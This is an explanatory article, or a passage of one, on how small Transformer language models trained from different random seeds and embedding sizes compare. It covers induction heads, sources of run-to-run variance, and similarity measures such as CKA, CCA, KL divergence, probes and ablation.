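# How small Transformers differ across random seeds and embedding sizes during training

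## What is a small Transformer, and what does its random seed set?

A Transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols) and, in the form discussed here, predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are Transformers. Before training, a program sets the model's weights to random numbers, and training then gradually adjusts them to improve the predictions. The program derives its random choices from a single number, the random seed. Changing the seed changes the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. Two runs with different seeds tend to end with nearly the same prediction error, but it is harder to tell whether they have produced the same model. Researchers have studied this question mostly on small Transformers. These are toy models that sort short lists, add numbers that wrap around like hours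 on a clock (modular addition) or imitate simple random processes called Markov chains, and language models with up to about 400 million parameters.

### One token through one layer

As an example, we can follow the second "cat" in the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" through a model with a single layer, treating each word as one token. The model first looks up the token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The row for "cat" is a list of, say, 64 numbers. The length of that list is the embedding size, which papers also call the width, d_model or d. Many designs add a second vector of the same length that encodes the token's position.

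The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each component reads from it and adds a result back in, while the stream itself does no processing. The embedding size is therefore the length of the vector throughout the model, not just in the lookup table.

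Attention heads act next. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for each token. For the second "cat", the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "cat". In symbols, with x_j for the stream at position j, the head adds to position i the vector

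W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where A_ij = softmax over j ≤ i of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j),

apart from a fixed scaling of the scores. The weights A determine where the head reads, and the product W_O W_V determines what it copies. Information passes between positions only here.

The feed-forward block (also called the MLP) comes after attention. It expands the vector at each position from d numbers to about 4d, applies a nonlinear function, and contracts the result back to d. As *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) points out, the block uses the same weights at every position and does not mix tokens. Like attention, it adds its output to the stream. Most designs also rescale the stream before each block, which takes very few parameters.

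At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector at "cat" into one score per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "sat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is 1.39; at 0.9, the loss is 0.11. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of 10.8. Training averages the loss over many positions and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

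### Embedding size and parameter count

The query, key, value and output matrices of one layer, taken over all its heads, usually have d × d entries each, so attention has 4d² parameters. The two feed-forward matrices have d × 4d entries each, which adds 8d². The total is 12d² parameters per layer, the rule of thumb that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used for model size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Doubling the embedding size therefore quadruples the number of parameters in a layer, from 49,152 at d = 64 to 196,608 at d = 128.

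The embedding matrix has one row of d entries per token, so it grows only in proportion to d. In a tiny model it can still be much larger than the rest of the model. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, it would hold 3.2 million entries at d = 64, about 65 times as many as the layer. With a toy task's vocabulary of about 100 symbols, it would hold about 6,400. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts because the trends were much cleaner without them. Two published sizes for the same small model can therefore differ a lot just because one includes embeddings and the other doesn't.

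Real designs also depart from the 12d² rule. *NeuronFabric* (2026) describes a four-layer model with d = 88 that learned to write Shakespeare-like text byte by byte. Its feed-forward blocks expand to 3d instead of 4d, so each layer has 77,440 parameters instead of the 92,928 that the rule predicts. Its embedding matrix covers 256 possible bytes and has 22,528 entries, which the model reuses for the unembedding. The model has about 334,000 parameters in total. Each layer has four attention heads of 22 dimensions each. In a design like this, increasing d adds parameters, widens the residual stream, and requires either larger heads or more of them, so an experiment that sets out to vary only d changes all of these together.

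### Why an induction head needs two layers

In the one-layer model, the head at the second "cat" can attend to "sat" if words like "sat" often follow "cat" in the training data. But it can't use the fact that "sat" followed "cat" earlier in the text, because the key at "sat" depends only on that token and its position, not on the word before it.

A second layer removes the obstacle. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the stream at "sat" also contains "the previous token was cat". A head in the second layer then matches the current token, "cat", to the identity copied to "sat", attends there and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. This second head is called an induction head, though some authors use the name for the pair. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models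 but not in one-layer models.

The rule of predicting B after A B … A applies to any tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define induction heads. They ran models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary text could not help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token and made that token more likely as output. Because the definition is based on behaviour, researchers can apply it to a large model whose weights nobody can interpret.

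### What the seed fixes

A computer's random-number generator is deterministic, so it produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. That series determines a model's initial weights and usually the order of its training examples. In models with dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step, it also determines which units are switched off. To make comparisons fair, *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) uses the same seed for both arms of its paired runs, so they share initial weights, data order and dropout masks.

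"Data order" is sometimes too weak a term for what the seed sets, because the seed can also change the training sequences themselves. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides probably the largest public collection of language models at these sizes that differ only by seed, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Its software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed changes where the text is cut, and the runs never see quite the same sequences. The paper uses the term "batch composition" rather than "data order".

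"A different seed" also means different things in different experiments. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed sets both initial weights and data order for one group of image models, but only the initial weights for the Transformers trained on chess. Separating the two effects requires giving each its own seed, and studies that did so suggest that both matter. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) ran every combination of a set of weight seeds and a set of order seeds on already pretrained models, where only a final classification layer started from random weights. The two contributed about equally to the variation in scores. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found that the two had about equal influence when models were tested on inputs unlike the training data. Van der Wal and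 colleagues released a few extra 160-million-parameter runs that vary only the data order or only the initial weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to track how much different kinds of text contributed to learning over time. The contributions changed somewhat more with the data order than with the initial weights, but this is weak evidence at most because it comes from only a handful of runs.

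### What the seed does not fix

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different answers. A graphics processor may split one long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern specific to that chip. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that this is why a run can be repeatable on one machine and still disagree with an identical run on another. Sometimes a run isn't repeatable even on one machine. PyTorch is the most widely used training software, and its documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026), lists three fast attention routines that are non-deterministic by default in the backward pass, the part of each step that computes how to change the weights.

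Such tiny differences grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a result by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 non-deterministic training runs of a small graph network (not a Transformer) produced 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar loss.

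This is a solvable engineering problem, though solving it usually slows training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts how Chen and colleagues recorded and replayed the random choices in training, patched the non-deterministic operations, and reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. Unless experimenters take steps like these, a difference between two seeds includes some arithmetic noise, and running the same seed twice may not give the same model.

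### Four senses of "the same model"

In the strictest sense, two runs are the same only if all their weights are identical. This is too strict to be of much use, because two runs can differ in every weight and still compute exactly the same function. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that one can swap any two hidden units in a layer and adjust the connecting weights to match without changing the network's function. A feed-forward block at d = 64 has 256 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 500 digits. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it or write to it, without changing what the model does.

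Having *the same representations* is a looser requirement. It means that the vectors inside two models arrange the same inputs in the same way, so that tokens close together in one model are close together in the other. A comparison should ignore the rotations and reorderings just described. Even a perfect match would not show that both models use the same information, since a vector can contain information that no later component uses.

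Two models have *the same mechanism* if they turn input into output by the same computation. How similar two computations must be to count as the same is partly a matter of choice. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained a model with three layers and one head in each. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so it can occupy layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3, and the initial weights determined which pair it used. All three circuits copy a label forward and then match against it, so it seems more natural to call them one mechanism built from different heads than three mechanisms.

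The contrast is starker in the same paper's two-layer models, where an induction circuit competed with plain memory, a stored table of which token usually follows which. Musat and colleagues give the example of "Alan", which in computer science books often precedes "Turing" but sometimes another surname, such as "Baker". Suppose one model had only the stored table and another had only the induction circuit. If a text had already mentioned Alan Turing, both would complete "Alan" correctly. If it had instead mentioned the mathematician Alan Baker, the model with the table would still predict "Turing", while the model with the induction circuit would predict "Baker".

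*The same behaviour* can therefore mean the same behaviour on inputs like the training data or on inputs unlike it. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data measures only the first. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, models were trained from five initialisation seeds and three data-order seeds. Neither kind of seed affected accuracy on familiar inputs, but both changed how the models generalised to unfamiliar ones. Models with equal accuracy may also give different answers, since two models that each get 80 per cent of questions right may fail on different questions.

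### Why researchers use small models

The first reason to use small models is the cost of training many of them. Measuring how much runs vary takes more than one run, and a few runs will probably miss a rare outcome. Bali and colleagues trained each of their designs with two, four or eight layers 50 times from different seeds, but managed only five runs of a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of computing costs, preferring more seeds and more saved checkpoints to larger models.

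The second reason is that researchers can often read a small model's mechanism directly from its weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model with a vocabulary of 32 tokens and re-expressed its weight matrices in terms of tokens and positions. The first layer's matrix had a bright line just off the diagonal, which means that each position attends to the one before it. The second layer's matrix showed each token matching its copied label. Together, these few matrices describe the model's behaviour on every possible input. A small vocabulary matters as much as a small number of layers here, because with about 50,000 tokens, a single expanded matrix for a one-layer model has some 2.5 billion entries, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

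These results are clear partly because both studies removed the feed-forward blocks, which hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard layer. For small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the models' ability to learn from context. Their causal evidence was weaker for small models with feed-forward blocks, and they had only correlations for large models.

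## How can two trained models be compared?

The most direct way to compare two runs would be to line up their weights and measure how far apart they are. That doesn't work, because reordering a layer's hidden units changes the weights but not the function. The formula for a feed-forward block with 256 hidden units shows why. Apart from a constant, the block adds to the residual stream the vector

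Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j), summed over j = 1, …, 256,

where w_j and b_j determine what unit j responds to, σ is the nonlinear function, and a_j is the vector the unit writes. A sum comes out the same in any order, so all 256! orderings of the units give the same function, as long as each unit keeps its own w, b and a.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry and another that holds only for some nonlinear functions. With ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, multiplying a unit's w and b by ten and dividing its a by ten doesn't change the output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that GELU, a smoother function common in language models, allows reordering but not rescaling.

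Attention has symmetries too. The order of the heads is arbitrary because the layer adds up their outputs. Within a head, only the dot products of queries and keys affect where it attends, so one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and adjust the key matrix to cancel the change. According to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), some position encodings restrict this freedom, including RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their place in the text.

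A low cosine similarity between two models' weights is therefore weak evidence that the models compute different functions. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For two unrelated random blocks with 32,768 weights each, it is usually within about 0.01 of zero. The similarity between a trained block and its shuffled copy can be almost as low, even though the two compute the same function.

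### Accuracy, kappa and KL divergence

Outputs can be compared directly, because two models with the same vocabulary assign probabilities to the same list of tokens. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right, but it doesn't show which ones. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 items right. If they fail on the same 100, they are both right or both wrong on every item, so they agree on 100 per cent. If their failures don't overlap, they differ on 200 items and agree on 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 per cent of items and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent by chance.

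Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the models were independent. Here p_e is 0.82. Kappa is 1 if the errors coincide, 0 if they overlap only as much as chance predicts, and −0.11 if they never overlap. If the models share 50 of their 100 errors, they agree on 90 per cent of items, which sounds high, but kappa is only 0.44.

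Kappa becomes unstable when accuracy is close to perfect because it then depends on only a few items. If two models each get 99 per cent of 1,000 items right, each makes ten errors, and every error they share raises kappa by about 0.1. Agreement on correctness can also overstate agreement on answers, since two models may both fail a multiple-choice question by choosing different wrong options. Calculating kappa from the answers themselves, with p_e based on how often each model gives each answer, corrects this.

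A language model produces a whole probability distribution rather than a single answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two such distributions, p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_s p(s) log(p(s) / q(s)), summed over all tokens s.

Suppose that after "the cat" one run gives "sat" a probability of 0.9 and "ran" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both runs predict "sat", but with different probabilities. The KL divergence, which measures this difference, is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. With the runs swapped it is 0.31, because the measure isn't symmetric. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how alike a group of seeds is by averaging the divergence over pairs of runs and many contexts, then reversing the sign so that a higher value means closer agreement.

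Other researchers had correlated the runs' surprisals (the loss on each token) instead of measuring KL divergence. Fehlauer and colleagues give two cases in which correlation is misleading. Two freshly initialised models both give nearly equal probability to every token, but their surprisals have a correlation close to zero because the small remaining differences are noise. Two models that reproduce only word frequencies, one with a sharper distribution than the other, have a correlation close to one although their probabilities differ. KL divergence gets both cases right, but it requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens. It also measures only agreement, so two untrained models have a very low KL divergence even though neither predicts text well.

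A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that two models have similar internal representations. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final vectors (those it passes to the unembedding) into the other's, under the mild condition that the vectors don't all lie in a smaller subspace. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is no longer guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

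Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. Each token's unembedding vector is a spoke of a wheel, and each input's vector lies near the spoke of the token that should follow it. Shuffling the spokes, and moving each cluster of inputs along with its spoke, gives a second model. Every input is still nearest to the right token, but the tokens that come second and third have changed. As the spokes get longer, softmax gives almost all the probability to the nearest token, so the order of the others matters less and the KL divergence between the models shrinks towards zero. The input vectors stay fixed as the spokes lengthen, and for some shuffles no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Nielsen and colleagues also show that when each input has one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss with representations that are far from linearly equivalent.

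### Comparing the vectors inside

To compare representations, researchers run both models on the same n inputs and collect the vectors from one layer of each model in matrices X and Y, with one row per input. They then subtract each column's mean. The table below shows a made-up case with four inputs and two dimensions. Model B's vectors are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, and model C's are model A's with the second coordinate multiplied by four.

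| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Input 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| Input 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Input 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −4) |
| Direct cosine with A | | 0 | 1 |
| CCA with A | | 1 | 1 |
| CKA with A | | 1 | 0.47 |

Direct cosine similarity compares each input's vector in one model with its vector in the other. It is zero for A and B on every input, even though the four points form the same shape in both. The measure assumes that the models share the same axes, but training from different seeds does not ensure this.

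Centred kernel alignment (CKA) removes that assumption by comparing the shapes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For A and B, XᵀX has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 2 and 8, and the non-zero entries of YᵀX are 8 and −2. The numerator is 64 + 4 = 68, and so is the denominator, √68 × √68, so CKA is exactly 1. There is a more intuitive reading of the formula. For each model, write down the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n table. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the vectors changes none of the proportions in a table, so CKA ignores all three. It also works for models with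 different embedding sizes, since both tables are n × n.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores more differences between models than CKA does. It finds a direction w in one model's space and a direction v in the other's for which the projections Xw and Yv correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of projections to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is usually the average of these correlations. Any invertible linear map leaves this score unchanged, even if it stretches some directions more than others, so C matches A perfectly under CCA but scores only 0.47 under CKA.

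Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against ignoring stretches, as CCA does, even though the next layer can undo a stretch by adjusting its weights. First, they prove that once the embedding size reaches the number of inputs, any measure with CCA's invariance gives the same score whatever the vectors are. Two untrained models with d = 512 would match perfectly on 500 inputs. Second, training depends on scale. Runs from different seeds tend to develop similar high-variance directions, and a measure that treats all directions alike discards that similarity.

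Two variants of CCA partly address this. SVCCA first discards the directions with little variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original vectors. Both still look only for linear relations. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested what that could miss in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*. They took vectors from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and passed them through a random invertible neural network to create a second set with a known non-linear relation to the first. When they tried to recover that relation, the remaining distance was 0.31 with CCA, 0.14 with SVCCA and 0.006 with their own invertible network. The test favours their method, since the relation was of the kind it can learn. A flexible enough invertible map can also match almost any two sets of distinct points, so a good match is weaker evidence of similarity.

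### How CKA goes wrong

CKA is probably the most common measure in this literature, and researchers have documented its failures in detail. If one input's vector lies very far from the others in one model, its entries dominate that model's table of dot products, and agreement on thousands of other inputs hardly affects the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues derived a formula for this effect and demonstrated it on an image classifier in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). They also moved the vectors of a whole class of images without crossing a boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered vectors quickly fell to zero, even though one linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90 per cent accuracy.

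CKA scores can be changed deliberately with little effect on accuracy. Davari and colleagues retrained a classifier so that a grid of CKA scores between its layers formed pictures, including a Christmas tree and a goblin. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent before retraining and between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent afterwards. Ordinary training has no such objective, and Davari and colleagues don't reject CKA altogether, but the experiment shows that the score is weak evidence of what a network does. CKA can also be misleadingly high. The early layers of a trained network had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained one, although the filters in those layers looked completely different.

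The score also depends on how many coordinates a model uses for each piece of information. In the table above, replacing the second coordinate with sixteen copies of it would have the same effect on CKA as multiplying it by four. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push CKA towards zero for two networks that compute the same function. Noise can raise or lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* shows that strong irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes a case where adding noise raised it.

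CKA's most important failure for comparing embedding sizes is that it rises with width even when two models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score expected by chance grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs, when d is small compared with n. For independent random vectors with normally distributed entries, it is roughly d/(n + d). With 500 inputs, that is 0.11 at d = 64 and 0.51 at d = 512. A researcher who used the same 500 inputs at every width could therefore conclude that wider models agree more when only the chance score had changed.

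Their correction shuffles the rows of one matrix, so that each input's vector in one model is paired with a different input's vector in the other, and recomputes the score. Repeating this 200 times shows what scores chance produces. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is (CKA − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. With τ at 0.51, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.18. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reporting only the best match also commonly inflates scores. The same method corrects for this if the shuffled data go through the same search. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* instead uses a "debiased" version of CKA, which did not rise with noise in that case.

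Gröger and colleagues also recommend a measure that depends much less on width. It finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each model and computes the fraction that the two lists share. With n inputs, the fraction expected by chance is k/(n − 1) at any embedding size, or about 0.02 for ten neighbours among 500 inputs. This measure and CKA can disagree for harmless reasons. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a reply to Gröger and colleagues, shows that two models may rank all distances between inputs in the same order, and so share every neighbour, yet fail a CKA test because one model stretches long distances more than the other.

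### Subspace angles and probes

When only a few directions in a layer matter for a task, two models can be compared by the subspaces those directions span rather than by their whole sets of vectors. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. Two lines have just one such angle, the ordinary angle between them. The subspaces nearly coincide when all the angles are near zero, and they are nearly perpendicular when all the angles are near 90 degrees.

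Like direct cosine similarity, these angles assume shared axes. If one model stores a pair of variables in its first two coordinates and another stores the same pair in its third and fourth, the angles are 90 degrees, while CCA is 1. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports this pattern in small Transformers trained from three seeds, with angles of 75 to 90 degrees and CCA near 0.99. Wide angles between seeds are expected anyway, since two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 3/64, or about 0.05. The angles are more informative between checkpoints of one run, which start from the same axes.

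A probe tests for a particular piece of information. To find out whether a layer contains a variable y, a researcher fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts y from the layer's vector h:

choose w and c to minimise Σ_i (w · h_i + c − y_i)².

The researcher then tests the probe on inputs not used to fit it. If its predictions are good, y is *decodable* from the layer. Because the axes differ between seeds, each run needs its own probe, and equal scores mean only that y is about equally easy to read from both models. A non-linear probe may also compute y itself from other information in the vector, instead of reading a value the model has already computed.

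### Attention patterns and ablation

Attention patterns are easier to compare across seeds than vectors are, because their rows and columns correspond to tokens rather than arbitrary axes. Bali and colleagues flatten a head's table of attention weights into a vector and compute its cosine similarity with the vector for each head in the same layer of another run. They average these similarities over a set of prompts, keep the highest, and average that over the other runs. The order of the heads therefore doesn't affect the result.

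The measure covers only where a head attends, not what it copies, so two heads with identical patterns may do different things. Its baseline is also well above zero because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which gives all patterns some shared structure, especially in short prompts. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that spreads its attention evenly have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a fifty-token prompt. Scores from prompts of different lengths are therefore hard to compare, and choosing the best match among several heads inflates them further.

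To establish what a model relies on, one has to intervene on it, which none of the measures so far does. Ablation removes a component and measures how much performance drops. To ablate a subspace spanned by the columns of Q, one replaces each vector h by h − QQᵀh. The subspace is *necessary* for a task if performance then falls to about chance, and *sufficient* if performance is maintained when one keeps only QQᵀh. Schiffman requires a subspace to be both necessary and sufficient.

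One test isn't enough because a model can store information redundantly. If it holds two copies of the same information, either is sufficient but neither is necessary, and an experimenter who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the information didn't matter. Bali and colleagues mention "backup" circuits that Transformers use only when the primary circuit fails. An experimenter can also wrongly conclude that information does matter, because removing part of a vector can produce values that the later layers never received in training, and performance may collapse for that reason alone. A fair test therefore also removes a random component of the same size for comparison.

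### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A probe can decode a variable from a model's activations even if that variable doesn't affect the output. For example, a model's last step might use only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector, while the second holds the length of the sentence. A probe would recover the length perfectly, but erasing it would not change the output. In a real model, such a variable might be a by-product of an earlier computation or correlate with something the model does use.

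In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) looked for this gap in a task where all the relevant variables are known. They trained two-layer Transformers with one head per layer on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. The depth is the number of brackets still open, so in this example it goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

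In a model with an embedding size of 64, a linear probe's predictions of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67. In four versions trained on harder sequences, linear probes accounted for 71 to 89 per cent of the variation in depth, but ablating the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners. Blocking the second layer's attention from each closing position to the top of the stack reduced that accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random attention link reduced it by 0.014.

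The result was similar for a second variable, the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the two directions the probe identified as best encoding it had no effect, whereas removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197 on average. So removing two directions can lower accuracy, but the probe's directions mattered less than random ones.

The model may still use depth or distance. The probes took their vectors from the final block, after the model had already used attention to find the matching bracket, so erasing a variable there can't show whether attention depended on it earlier. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They report no random control for this test, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to those directions. The accuracy measure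 also leaves out predictions of when a sequence may end and when a bracket must close. Depth determines both in these sequences, so testing those predictions could have given a different result.

Ablations can also mislead when comparing seeds. One extra run reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in its first layer rather than its second. In a companion experiment on matching verbs to their subjects, blocking the second-layer link reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs. The fourth run carried some of the information through its first layer and failed only when Sharma and colleagues blocked the link in both layers.

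## How much do final loss and accuracy differ between seeds?

Final loss usually differs very little between seeds. In *Three-Phase Transformer*, Abu Ayyash (2026) trained a 5.5-million-parameter model on simple stories from five initialisations, with the same data order each time. The paper reports perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The five runs ended at 13.79, 13.83, 13.84, 13.89 and 13.90, with a mean of 13.85 and a standard deviation of 0.046. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the approximate standard deviation of the loss, 0.0033. Three runs of a 123-million-parameter version had a standard deviation of 0.095 in perplexity, or about 0.006 in loss.

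A spread this small can still be as large as the effects researchers are looking for. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas describes training a 163-million-parameter model on 3.3 billion tokens and testing changes to the recipe with one run each. Capping unusually large gradients lowered the test loss by 0.014, and adding bias terms to the attention layers lowered it by 0.023. When Thomas retrained the unchanged baseline from two new seeds, the test loss was 0.018 and 0.038 lower than in the original run. Retraining it from the original seed on another machine, more than a month later, reproduced every weight exactly, so arithmetic noise can't explain these differences.

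Most studies of language-model training don't measure variation between seeds, mainly because repeated runs are expensive. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration and used its computing budget for tuning instead. As a guide to the noise, it cites four-seed experiments on 134-million-parameter models, where the standard deviation of the loss was at most 0.011. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly all its models of 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters, and notes that repeating runs with independent seeds is uncommon at that scale.

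### Initial weights or data order?

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied.

If the two sources acted separately, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add up, and varying both would give √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or 0.0105. To see why the real figure can be lower, write the final loss of a run with initialisation i and data order j as

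L_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij.

Here μ is the average loss, a_i is the effect of the initialisation whatever the data order, b_j is the effect of the data order whatever the initialisation, and c_ij is the effect specific to their combination. Both a and c still vary when the data order is fixed, and both b and c still vary when the initialisation is fixed, so adding the two variances counts the variance of c twice. Taken at face value, the measurements imply that c accounts for about 63 per cent of the total variance, a for 23 per cent and b for 14 per cent. On these figures, whether an initialisation is good or bad depends mostly on the data order it is paired with.

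We would expect this if training greatly amplifies small differences. Changing either source alone would then produce nearly the full range of outcomes, and changing both would add little variation. Summers and Dinneen's finding about one-bit changes is an extreme case. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated that finding on image classifiers but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

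Five runs per condition are too few to establish the 63 per cent figure, or even to rule out simple addition. With five runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The full grid of seeds in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* provides better evidence. Fixing one source of randomness there reduced the standard deviation only slightly, whereas simple addition of two equal sources would have cut it to 71 per cent of its full value. Those models were already pretrained, though, so the result may not apply to training from scratch.

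Thomas concluded instead that most of the noise came from the initial weights and little from the training loop. Thomas reported standard deviations of 0.0121 when only the weights varied and 0.0087 when only the training loop did, but calculated both without dividing by the number of runs. The table shows the values recalculated from the published losses, with the usual divisor of n − 1.

| What varied | Kim and colleagues, 5 runs each | Thomas, 3 runs each |
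| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 | 0.0085 |
| Training randomness only | 0.0072 (data order) | 0.0061 (chiefly dropout) |
| Both | 0.0082 | 0.0190 |

The correction leaves the ratio between Thomas's two sources at 1.4, but three runs are too few to establish a ratio that small. A standard deviation estimated from three runs could be half or twice the true value, and is sometimes much further off. The "both" figure is so much larger than the other two that the formula above would give c a negative variance, which is impossible and suggests that the estimates are mostly noise. The two experiments also varied different things. The only randomness Thomas identifies in the training loop is dropout, so the result is little evidence about data order.

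Earlier results were also mixed. Jordan lists two studies in which initialisation affected how predictions changed between runs more than data order did, and one in which data order had the larger effect. This disagreement is unsurprising if most of the variation comes from the combination of the two, because their separate effects are then small and hard to measure.

Runs with nearly the same loss can still make quite different predictions. Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of three of their 300-million-parameter models, and the combined loss was lower than the limit they had estimated for a single model of any size trained with the same recipe. The models' predictions must have differed, because averaging identical models would not have changed the loss. Varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of this benefit, and varying the data order helped somewhat more.

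### Why benchmark scores vary more

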